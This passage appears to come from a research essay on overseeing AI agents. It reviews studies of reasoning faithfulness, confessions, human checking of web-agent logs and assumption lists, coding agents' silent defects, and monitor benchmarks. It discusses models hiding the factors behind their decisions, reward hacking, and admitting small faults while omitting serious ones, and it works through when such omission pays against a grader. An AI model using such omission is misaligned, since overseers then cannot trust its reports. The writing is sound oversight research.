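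The AI safety organization Redwood Research thinks inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have exposed the error. If 8% of the inputs contained reasoning text, the chance that a random 100 would include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. But a separate error in Opus 4.6's training affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and the same inspection would miss an error that rare about 99% of the time.

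A more systematic check is to intervene on a finished episode by changing only its reasoning text, then see whether the reward changes. If it does, the reasoning has an unintended effect on the reward.

It isn't clear how much harm these errors did. A Redwood Research staff member guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but mainly for reasons other than these errors. For example, Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which does get graded in training, and they may not distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers.

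A developer therefore has to be careful how she uses an admission. Turpin and colleagues suggest using it to find and fix the flaw in the reward before training again, or discarding individual responses that admit a hack once the model is in use. Neither approach teaches the model to withhold admissions.

### Making explanations depend on causes

Developers can also try to make the written reasoning determine the answer. Turpin and colleagues mention systems in which a language model translates a question into symbolic steps and a separate program computes the answer from them, much as classical planners work from a written model. Training could make an ordinary language model's answers depend more on its written reasoning. A developer would alter some of the model's reasoning texts and reward it for giving the answers the altered texts support. After this training, if the reviewer's text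 argued for phoning the customer, the reviewer would be more likely to phone.

This would make the text matter more but, as with the lending model, the text could still leave out the deciding factor.

Another remedy is to show the reward model which inputs caused the answer. A reward model given only an answer and an explanation can't distinguish the real reason from a plausible one, so it may reward whichever sounds better. The support company could rerun each of the reviewer's decisions with the closed status hidden. If a sign-off turns into a phone call, the status mattered, and the reward model can use that result to give a lower score to an explanation that omits it. The company should score only an explanation that the reviewer writes after deciding, since scoring the reasoning text would create the pressure that Baker and colleagues warn about.

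The grader would have evidence only about inputs that somebody had thought to vary. The closed status is easy to hide because it is a field in the log, but to test whether the belief that satisfied customers stay silent mattered, the company would have to change what the reviewer has learned about customers.

### Reports that a grader can't confirm

The case for confessions depends on honesty being what Barak and colleagues call "the path of least resistance". Describing what happened should be easier for a model than inventing a coherent account that the grader will accept.

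But a model could mislead by admitting a few small faults and leaving out the serious one, without telling an elaborate lie. Let d be the chance that the grader detects the omission and m the chance that it wrongly rejects a true admission, and suppose both carry the same penalty. Admitting the serious fault then gives the model a higher expected reward only if m is smaller than d.

With the word counts, m was probably close to zero, because anyone can count the words in a sentence. But if the support agent has worked out that its closing message keeps dissatisfied customers quiet, a grader reading the log might have a 1% chance of noticing this unaided and a 5% chance of dismissing the agent's explanation as speculation. The agent would then do better to say nothing. The developer could reverse this by penalising a detected omission more than five times as heavily as a rejected admission,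 but she would need a rough idea of both probabilities to set the penalty.

A mistaken grader can reward false confessions. A model that reports the truth and a model that reports whatever the grader will accept write the same confession when the grader is right, but the second model gets a higher reward when the grader is wrong. If the grader also treats closed tickets as solved, as the manager does, it will mark down an agent that correctly reports otherwise. OpenAI's method doesn't need correct labels, so confessions can be added to nearly any training task, but this also means that no label would reveal an error shared by the grader and the model.

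The best reply is that tailoring a confession to what a grader will reward is difficult. A model would have to predict what each grader will judge to be true and how closely it will check, and would lose some reward when it guessed wrong. If developers train confessions across many tasks, with graders that have access to different information, a general habit of reporting what happened may be easier to learn than a separate calculation for every grader. Li and colleagues' results make this more plausible, because a small amount of training on quiz mistakes had broad effects.

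I don't think the existing experiments settle the matter, though.

The weak grader couldn't find the miscounted sentences on its own, but it could confirm them once a confession pointed them out. Li and colleagues knew all the hidden objectives because they had written them. Neither experiment included a fault that checkers couldn't confirm even after it was reported.

Developers could get closer to that case by building tasks with shortcuts that a grader would never spot unaided, and telling the grader about them in advance. They could reward the model for reporting these shortcuts, then test it on tasks with different ones. But somebody would have to know about each shortcut to plant it, as with Turpin and colleagues' cues, so even a good result wouldn't show whether the model would also report links that nobody has thought of.

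## People checking a web agent that lists its assumptions

Even if an agent reported every link it relied on, an overseer would still have to read the report and work out which links were false. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how people check an agent's work, two of which tested whether a list of the agent's assumptions helps. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser.

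Magentic-UI logs its plan and actions as it works, with summaries and screenshots. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes features that keep people involved, including joint planning and "action guards", which make the agent ask for approval before it does something it can't undo. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

### Errors people missed in the ordinary log

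Participants in the first study gave the agent three tasks to run at the same time. It had to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out what a family of two adults and children aged two and five would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

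One of nine completed attempts at the pizza order was wrong, as were five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues graded leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

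On a similar task about the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently made the opposite assumption about where the family lived. The museum shows all its prices on one page, whereas the aquarium's site has a checkbox for residents, so the agent's assumption may have depended on the website's layout. An overseer who had learned the agent's habit on one site would have wrongly predicted its assumption on the other.

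Some participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another read in the log that the agent had added three items to the pizza order and believed it, but the order contained only two. Nine of the 12 complained that the log, plans or screenshots were wordy, repetitive or hard to follow.

The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. A better log wouldn't have settled this, because the agent couldn't have known which option a participant wanted, but the agent could have stated which one it used.

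### A flowchart, a cited summary and a list

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another was a short written summary of the answer and how the agent reached it, with links to screenshots. The third was a list of requirements and assumptions.

A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right, and the list shows a tick if the agent met it. An assumption is a choice that affects the answer but is hard to foresee before the task starts. An invented list for the aquarium task might run like this:

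- Requirement, ticked: find the price of annual passes for the family.
- Requirement, not ticked: find the price of a day ticket for a five-year-old.
- Assumption: the family doesn't live in Washington State.
- Assumption: all four visits fall on days with the same ticket price.

Participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, looked at finished tasks and said whether the agent's answer was right or wrong, or that they had too little information to tell. They could always open the full log.

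| Display | Correct judgements, wrong outputs | Correct judgements, right outputs | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The list did best, but each display was tested on its own three tasks, two with wrong outputs and one with a right output, so the errors in the list's tasks may have been easier to spot. The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, a difference of six judgements between the list and the flowchart.

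The scoring also differed between displays. During the study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues decided that "insufficient information" was a reasonable answer for some tasks and counted it as correct for those. They did so for both of the wrong outputs shown with the cited summary, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. This may have made the summary look better than it was, but it doesn't obviously explain the list's lead over the flowchart.

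The list was the slowest display overall, likely in part because participants went back to the full log eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the summary. One participant said the list left the context "very torn apart". On average, participants preferred the list to the other displays. But when the researchers asked eight of them which would best help them check an answer, the full log ranked first.

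Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart makes this judgement easy, because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one.

Ignoring the process is also risky. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent that had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the final figures passed the laboratory's automatic check, and the researchers found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. To expose the shortcut, a list would have needed to include the assumption "this fly represents the group",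 because a requirement such as "report the average speed" would have been marked as met.

Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took a similar approach in their final design.

### The list with links to the log

The third study had 12 new participants. The new display placed the list beside the full log, and clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement now had one of three marks: a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found enough information, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The comparison display was similar to the ordinary Magentic-UI log.

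Each participant judged eight outputs, four with each display, and half of the outputs were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays this time. Participants could use the web freely, had about five minutes per task, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. For example, among people who missed an error, average confidence was 1.18 points higher with the list. Dividing that by the spread of about 1.35 points gives 0.87, which the correction lowers to about 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

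| | Ordinary log | Log with linked list | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all outputs | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence after accepting a right output | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

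The four-point gain in accuracy is two judgements out of 48, both about correct outputs. Participants wrongly rejected two correct outputs with the ordinary log and none with the list. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with the ordinary log and the same number with the list.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary log, people who approved a wrong output were much less confident than people who approved a right one (3.64 against 5.05), so a company could have had a second person recheck low-confidence approvals. With the list, the two averages were 4.82 and 4.71, so confidence no longer helped identify wrong approvals.

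### What twelve people can show

These results don't rule out that the list helps. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the change in the share of errors caught would run from a fall of about 28 percentage points to a rise of 28. The researchers would have needed about 160 wrong outputs for each display, instead of 24, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 69% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

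The gain in speed is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero. Of the nine reported intervals, only the one for confidence after a missed error excludes zero, and only narrowly. If the list had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one interval would exclude zero about 37% of the time.

A later study gives better evidence that this kind of display raises confidence. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had 14 people check eight answers from a web agent, four of them wrong, and correct any mistakes. For half the tasks, participants could use a display of the web pages the agent had relied on, with the important parts highlighted. They reached right answers in an average of 130 seconds with the display and 168 without it. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with the display and 4.82 without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

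Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 17 of 28 cases without the display and 19 of 28 with it. The study supports a general rise in confidence but not the larger rise among people who were wrong, because Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for people who missed an error. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, without looking closely at whether those actions were correct.

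### Why the list may not have helped

Some people judged the list by whether it made sense, as others had judged the flowchart. One participant in the third study said that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so they felt the results were correct. But an assumption can make sense to a reader and still be false, particularly if the reader already shares it, as the support company's manager does. Participants relied on this reasoning less often than in the second study, so it is probably only part of the explanation. Other researchers have tried asking reviewers questions that force them to examine the assumptions.

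Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that false green ticks might have contributed to the higher confidence. If the agent wrongly recorded in its log that it had met a requirement, the researchers ticked that requirement. This is realistic for a display that takes its information from the agent, but it means that the tick is not independent evidence that the log is correct. One participant complained that the agent seemed "100% confident" because a tick leaves no room for doubt.

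A tick can also hide an assumed link. If the support company's reviewing agent used this display, "the customer's problem is solved" would be a requirement, and the agent would mark it as met because the ticket had stayed closed. The manager would see a green tick and perhaps an empty list of assumptions.

People also tended to check what they could easily judge right or wrong. Nine of the 12 participants checked things like arithmetic and often missed an error somewhere else. Some errors were hard to see in any list of the agent's actions. In one task, the agent named one member of Apple's board when the right answer had three names. In another, it reported that no film met the criteria, although one did. Every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task, though one pointed out that they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

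The experiment may have understated the difference between the displays, because many participants did the task themselves on the web. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. A busier reviewer might benefit more from the list, or might just glance at the ticks and approve.

### Lists written by hand

The researchers wrote all the lists themselves, so the studies test the display of assumptions, not an agent's ability to list them. An agent's own list could leave out ordinary assumptions, such as where a family lives, or include false ones, as the tool that listed assumptions in code did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that separate AI judges could track the requirements and assumptions. Other researchers have built AI monitors that generate lists of choices for a person to verify.

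Zhang and colleagues' display is automatic, so software can do part of the work. A language model selects the pages. Human annotators had also marked about 80% of its selections as evidence, and it found 86% of the pages they had marked. But finding a page the agent visited is probably easier than finding an assumption it never wrote down, because the page is already in the log.

### What participants praised and asked for

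Half of the participants in the second study praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. In the third study, one participant was glad to see at once that the agent had picked the most common of several dog breeds, which would have taken a lot of reading to find in the log. Half of the participants in that study thought assumptions would be more useful in their daily work than in the experiment. That seems plausible, because each task in the experiment had one official answer and wasn't the participant's own. People doing their own tasks can check assumptions against what they already know, such as where their family lives when they're buying aquarium tickets.

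Participants also wanted to see the alternatives the agent hadn't chosen. One said that citations lead a reader down the same path as the agent, while assumptions show that other paths exist. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested a related idea by having high-school graduates, in groups of 25, judge AI answers to science and maths problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong.

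| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept any answer. Arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues say that no other explanation did both, but their figures show that the summary of the model's reasoning also did, by smaller amounts. The fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47% is only about one standard error, which is enough to justify testing two-sided arguments on assumptions but not yet relying on them.

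Another request was for the agent to say what it had looked for and failed to find, and why. One participant ranked the list first for this reason, finding that the flowchart and the summary gave a false impression of confidence. Reporting failed searches would have helped with the missing youth price. Two participants worried that a list with few or no assumptions was probably leaving something out.

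Three participants wanted to change the requirements or assumptions and have the agent redo the work. *MUSE* (2026) tested something similar with agents that analyse data. Its tool attaches warnings to doubtful steps, and five participants could ask for a revision directly from a warning. Another five saw warnings from the same detection method but had to make any changes in a separate editor. Those who could ask for revisions resolved an average of 2.8 warnings, compared with 0.8 for those using the editor, though each group successfully completed nine of its ten tasks.

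Fifty-six percent of the warnings concerned assumptions about the structure of the data that the agent hadn't verified. Yet participants using *MUSE* asked for only two revisions in response to warnings about what the data meant, compared with seven for warnings about how the agent had tested its results. The researchers think people act on warnings that come with an obvious fix and tend to leave those that require knowledge of the subject. An agent can offer to test a model on more data, but someone who knows the business has to say whether a customer marked "inactive" has left or is only on holiday.

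## People questioned about the assumptions behind an AI's plan

People who saw a web agent's assumptions in a list caught no more of its errors than people who saw only the ordinary log, possibly because people can read a list without thinking much about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) therefore made people answer questions about an AI's assumptions before giving their final judgement of its work.

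Designers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function because it makes people stop and reason before they continue. Medicine and aviation use similar devices, such as checklists. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though people found the most effective ones frustrating.

### A quiz on the plan

In an online experiment, 214 people each reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks. For every task they saw a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it, both written in advance by GPT-4o. They rated how ready the work was, answered any questions their group received, rated the work again and wrote feedback. Three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft:

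- A report on user reviews of a note-taking app stressed the praise, although many of the reviews were complaints.
- A summary of a council meeting left out action items, which the task had asked for.
- A summary of new findings about the date of Anne Frank's death included irrelevant steps about her resilience and the importance of her diary.

One group of 45 people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and a second group of 50 answered "what if" questions. A third group of 59 answered both kinds, and a fourth group of 60 answered neither.

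In the app report, the faulty step was "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements". The quiz asked which assumptions lay behind it and offered these options, slightly reworded here:

- Praise keeps up the team's confidence, which matters most.
- People find a balanced account of good and bad points more persuasive.
- Other (write your own).

GPT-4o wrote the options, including one distractor for each step. Here the distractor must be the balanced account, since anyone who assumed that would have included the complaints. It describes what the plan should have done, so a participant who noticed that it didn't match the plan had found the planted error. A participant who ticked it mistook the plan for a balanced one, and the quiz didn't correct her, because the researchers treated no answer as right or wrong. She could also have skipped the question, because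 participants had to answer for only one step of their choice.

Every task came with the same "what if" questions: which step was most critical, and what would happen if that step failed or changed? These questions probably steered people away from some of the errors, because people can't pick a missing step as the most critical one and are unlikely to pick an irrelevant one.

The assumption questions gave more help. For the council summary, one option suggested that executives don't need to focus on action items, which almost states what the plan left out. An AI writing questions about its own plan might not give such a useful hint, because it would first have to notice what it had left out. The experiment therefore compared tailored questions with generic ones, as well as two ways of thinking about a plan.

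### What the questions changed

The assumption group accepted the fewest flawed outputs and the "what if" group accepted the most, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). No other difference in overreliance was significant, including that between the assumption group and the group that answered no questions. According to the abstract, the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which a reader could easily take to mean that they worked better than asking no questions.

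The published effect size implies that the assumption and "what if" groups differed by at most about 20 percentage points. It also implies that the test treated 285 judgements as independent, although they came from 95 people who each judged three flawed outputs. If some people are generally more careful than others, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The researchers could also have missed a real benefit over asking no questions. Even if all the judgements were independent, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 16 points or more.

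Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of accuracy on all five tasks, which adjusted for the task and for participants' thinking styles and experience with AI. In this model, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with assumption questions as with no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The model puts the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results:

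| Questions | Place by raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy, as published | Adjusted accuracy if the model's outcome was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Highest | 33% | 67% |
| Both kinds | Second | 42% | 58% |
| None | Third | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" | Lowest | 58% | 42% |

The paper nevertheless describes the two sets of results as consistent, and one passage interprets the assumption group's low figure as fewer mistakes.

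A likely explanation is that someone coded the outcome backwards, so the model predicts wrong answers instead of right ones. Two other results support this. In the raw data, people were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors, but the model shows the opposite. The model also links open-minded thinking to lower accuracy, when a link to higher accuracy would make more sense.

Reversing the outcome wouldn't explain why the appendix gives a second p-value, 0.33, for the comparison between assumption questions and no questions. The correction it names should have raised the first, 0.002, to only about 0.01, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

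The raw results therefore give some evidence that these assumption questions worked better than these "what if" questions, but they don't establish that assumption questions are better than none. As published, the adjusted model suggests that the questions did harm, so someone needs to check its coding before using it to resolve this.

The scoring also counted only the planted errors. For example, the council summary describes the vote as unanimous, but the transcript records only that the motion carried. A participant who caught this but didn't notice that the action items were missing would have counted as wrong.

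### Assumptions written for the quiz

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people as they tried both kinds of question. The questions led many of them back to source material they had skipped. One had skimmed the app report and didn't know where to start checking. After a quiz question about assumptions, this person returned to one step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information nobody had given it.

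Some interviewees thought they were learning about the AI itself. One said the assumptions "gave insight into how the AI thinks", and another felt they explained its motivation. But GPT-4o had written the assumptions separately, as material for a quiz. The plan for the app report stressed the praise because the researchers had told GPT-4o to include an error, not because of the team's confidence.

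An invented assumption can still help a reviewer find a bad step, so whether the assumption was invented may not matter to someone who only wants to correct a draft. It matters more if an overseer uses the stated assumption to predict what the agent will do next.

### Programmers who ran the wrong checks

In the writing tasks, participants could find the evidence against a faulty plan by looking closely at the screen, but programmers often have to produce such evidence themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people who knew Python each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the checks that participants had to run in another two, and passed those checks but contained a silent defect in the last two.

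Passing the checks was a proxy for meeting the requirements. The researchers disclosed the weakness of this proxy in the instructions, which warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Even so, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

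One task was to add up gym members' charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily expose this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues used records of what participants typed and ran to work out where their checking broke down:

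| What went wrong | Tasks |
|---|---|
| They relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| They added only generic checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| They tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Total not fixed | 43 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Most of these participants were active, and some asked the agent to check its own code. As one participant put it, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

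Programming knowledge also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund defect in nine of 12 attempts, but only one in 12 fixed a scheduling defect that merged back-to-back classes into one.

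A visible failure may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the result justifies a larger experiment and little more. If the effect is real, people reviewing an agent that is usually right will keep becoming less alert.

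After seeing how their first three solutions had fared, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the session, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they more often recognised the defect. Their confidence barely changed. Either the feedback or practice with the tasks could explain the improvement.

### Two answers to choose from

Another way to make people question an AI's answer is to show them an alternative. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied whether people and an AI together do better than either alone. They selected questions, ranging from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting deceptive AI assistants, on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. For each question, 46 people without specialist training saw the model's two most likely answers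 with brief explanations, then gave their own. The table compares their accuracy on 122 of these questions with that of people who saw no AI answers.

| GPT-5-mini's own answer | People alone | People shown its two likeliest answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points |

The gain was significant when the model was right (p = 0.006) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. Of those answers, 22% were correct, because the second suggestion was sometimes right. People who rejected both suggestions were right 29% of the time.

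The evidence for overreliance is weaker than it looks. The two gains differ by 12 points, only about 1.7 standard errors. Also, when the model was wrong, the suggestions misled people on some questions but didn't lower average accuracy.

Participants in the web-agent study had asked to see the options the agent rejected. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that an alternative helps mainly if the reader can check it. When people answered a question about a long story, a suggested answer gave them something to look for in the text. On some logic and science questions, people tended to stay with the first suggestion even though the second was correct. On the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, people got 3% right alone and 12% with the suggestions. They could search the web, but many probably didn't know enough to judge what they found. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might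 have done much better.

In another method, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and answered them, people supplied answers where its confidence was low, and the model combined everything into a final answer. This helped with questions that required looking up several separate facts, but it failed completely at spotting deceptive assistants.

In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The model turned this into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Across 17 conversations, the combined answers were never right, whereas most people working alone had been right about nine of them. Guessing yes or no would have scored about half, so the combined answers probably didn't address the question at all.

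An AI that writes the questions for its own reviewers can therefore leave out the one that matters. Asking people only about points on which the model is unsure wouldn't solve this, because on the deception tasks, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right.

### A question for the support company's manager

Suppose the support company quizzed its manager about the assumption that closed tickets are solved. The quiz might make her look at some tickets more closely, and knowing how customers behave might make her suspicious, but she still couldn't tell from the log which customers had given up.

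A more useful question would be, "If many of these problems were unsolved, what would look different?" For the gym charges, a programmer could answer that a refunded charge would leave a total above zero, and could test this in seconds. For the tickets, nothing in the log would look different, so the manager would need to look for evidence elsewhere.

None of the three studies tested a question like this. The "what if" questions were about what would happen if a step of the plan failed, which takes for granted that the step is worth doing. Silent defects would make a good first test, because researchers know where each one is. If programmers fix 39% of them without the question, an experiment would need about 90 attempts with the question and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. It would need more if each person made several attempts.

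## AI monitors that look for decisions the user was never told about

People can question an agent's decision only if they know about it. The record of a long task may run to hundreds of thousands of words, and the decision that matters may take up one line. An AI monitor could read the whole record and pick out the few decisions worth a person's time. Unlike SatisFix, it wouldn't depend on the agent's own report of what it reinterpreted, and it could examine the agent's actions as well as its reasoning text.

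*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for such monitors. It has three tests, each with 100 cases from software engineering.

### Three kinds of undisclosed decision

SpecGAP covers behaviour that an incomplete specification left open. The researchers took software projects with detailed documentation, deleted four or five requirements from each document where possible, and left the code unchanged. For example, a deleted requirement might specify how an evaluation scores unanswered questions, which can reverse the ranking of the models being compared. The monitor has to find the rule in the code, notice that the document omits it, and write a question for the user.

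In SilentSwap, the document stays complete, but each project's code contains five changes that contradict it, and all the existing tests still pass. For example, an evaluation that should accept only exact matches might accept any answer with a similar meaning, so its score no longer measures what the document says it does.

FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected. The monitor reads the session up to that point and must name the one decision the user most needs to confirm. In the paper's illustration, the agent's clean-up routine would delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

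The researchers built the answer key differently for each test:

- **SpecGAP:** the deleted requirements are the answers, but someone has to find the code behind each one. Language models searched for it in two independent ways, and human reviewers compared the results. They kept a model's account for 322 of the 484 requirements and corrected or combined the accounts for the rest.
- **SilentSwap:** every alteration has its own extra test, hidden from the monitor. The researchers ran that test on the original code, with only its own alteration, with only the other four, and with all five. It had to fail in exactly the two versions that contained its own alteration.
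- **FeedbackTrace:** the objection shows where to look, but the evidence has to come from earlier in the session. A model drafted each answer. Reviewers reworded all 100 drafts and changed the evidence in 36.

A second round of reviewers, who couldn't see the first round's labels, agreed with 92% to 94% of the answers in each test.

FeedbackTrace comes closest of the three to auditing assumed links, because its answers come from what real users wanted. But it includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. The support company's manager saw her score rise and had no reason to object, so a session like hers would never have entered the test.

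### A graph of what the agent did

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to organise the record for the monitor, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program builds it by fixed rules, without calling a language model:

1. It cuts the record into pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply, a tool call with its result, or a single statement of code. Each piece keeps a reference to its source.
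2. It groups the pieces into behaviours. In a session, a behaviour joins what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. In code, it joins a condition, an operation and a result.
3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task or function, and draws arrows between the groups. In code, an arrow means that one function calls another or supplies it with data. In a session, it means that one task refers to an earlier one or comes before the next.

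The monitor then reads the relevant parts of the graph alongside the requirements. For code, it sees passages of the document next to the source lines that seem to implement them. It still has to judge whether the two agree.

For the support agent, one behaviour might look like this:

```
asked:     deal with this customer's ticket
did:       sent the closing message   (log entry 212)
reported:  ticket closed              (log entry 213)
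```

A manager could use this to find the exact wording of the message. But the behaviour graph's arrows show order, references and data flow rather than cause and effect, so it isn't a causal graph. It has no variable for whether the customer's problem is solved, and it can't show why a closed ticket should mean a solved problem. It can only help someone find where the agent acted as if a closed ticket meant a solved problem.

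### Better at finding changes than at explaining decisions

The researchers tested eight models as monitors, with the graph and with the ordinary files or session record. All of the scores below run from 0 to 1:

- **Missing rules** is an F1 score for the requirements deleted in SpecGAP, with half credit for partial matches.
- **Changes located** measures how closely the lines the monitor picked overlap with the altered lines in SilentSwap. A pick counts only if the file and function are exactly right.
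- **Changes explained** gives a project 1 if the monitor correctly describes all five alterations, 0.5 if it describes four, and 0 otherwise.
- **Decision named** gives a FeedbackTrace session 1 if the monitor's answer means the same as the reference answer, 0.5 if it covers part of the same decision, and 0 otherwise.

Two language models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, judged everything except the locations, and the table shows the average of their scores. Each cell lists the score without the graph, then with it.

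| Monitor | Missing rules | Changes located | Changes explained | Decision named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.678 → 0.710 | 0.443 → 0.518 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
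| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.268 → 0.288 | 0.460 → 0.485 |

The graph helped monitors find altered code more than it helped them explain the alterations. Averaged over all eight models, the location score rose by 0.15 and the explanation score by 0.03. GPT-5.6 Sol improved greatly at locating the right lines but not at explaining what had changed.

The gains in naming the decision were also smaller in real sessions, at 0.05 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.480 to 0.493, equivalent to about one more fully correct answer in 100 sessions. That gain is about a seventh of the gap between the two judges' scores for the same answers (0.540 and 0.445). GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse with the graph, while Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 gained more than Sol. No model scored above 0.52, even though the models were told that every session contained a decision to find.

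These scores probably understate what monitors can do. Six of the eight models ran with reasoning switched off, and the other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, ran at a low reasoning setting. None of the eight was among the strongest models of late 2026.

### Misses with the evidence in view

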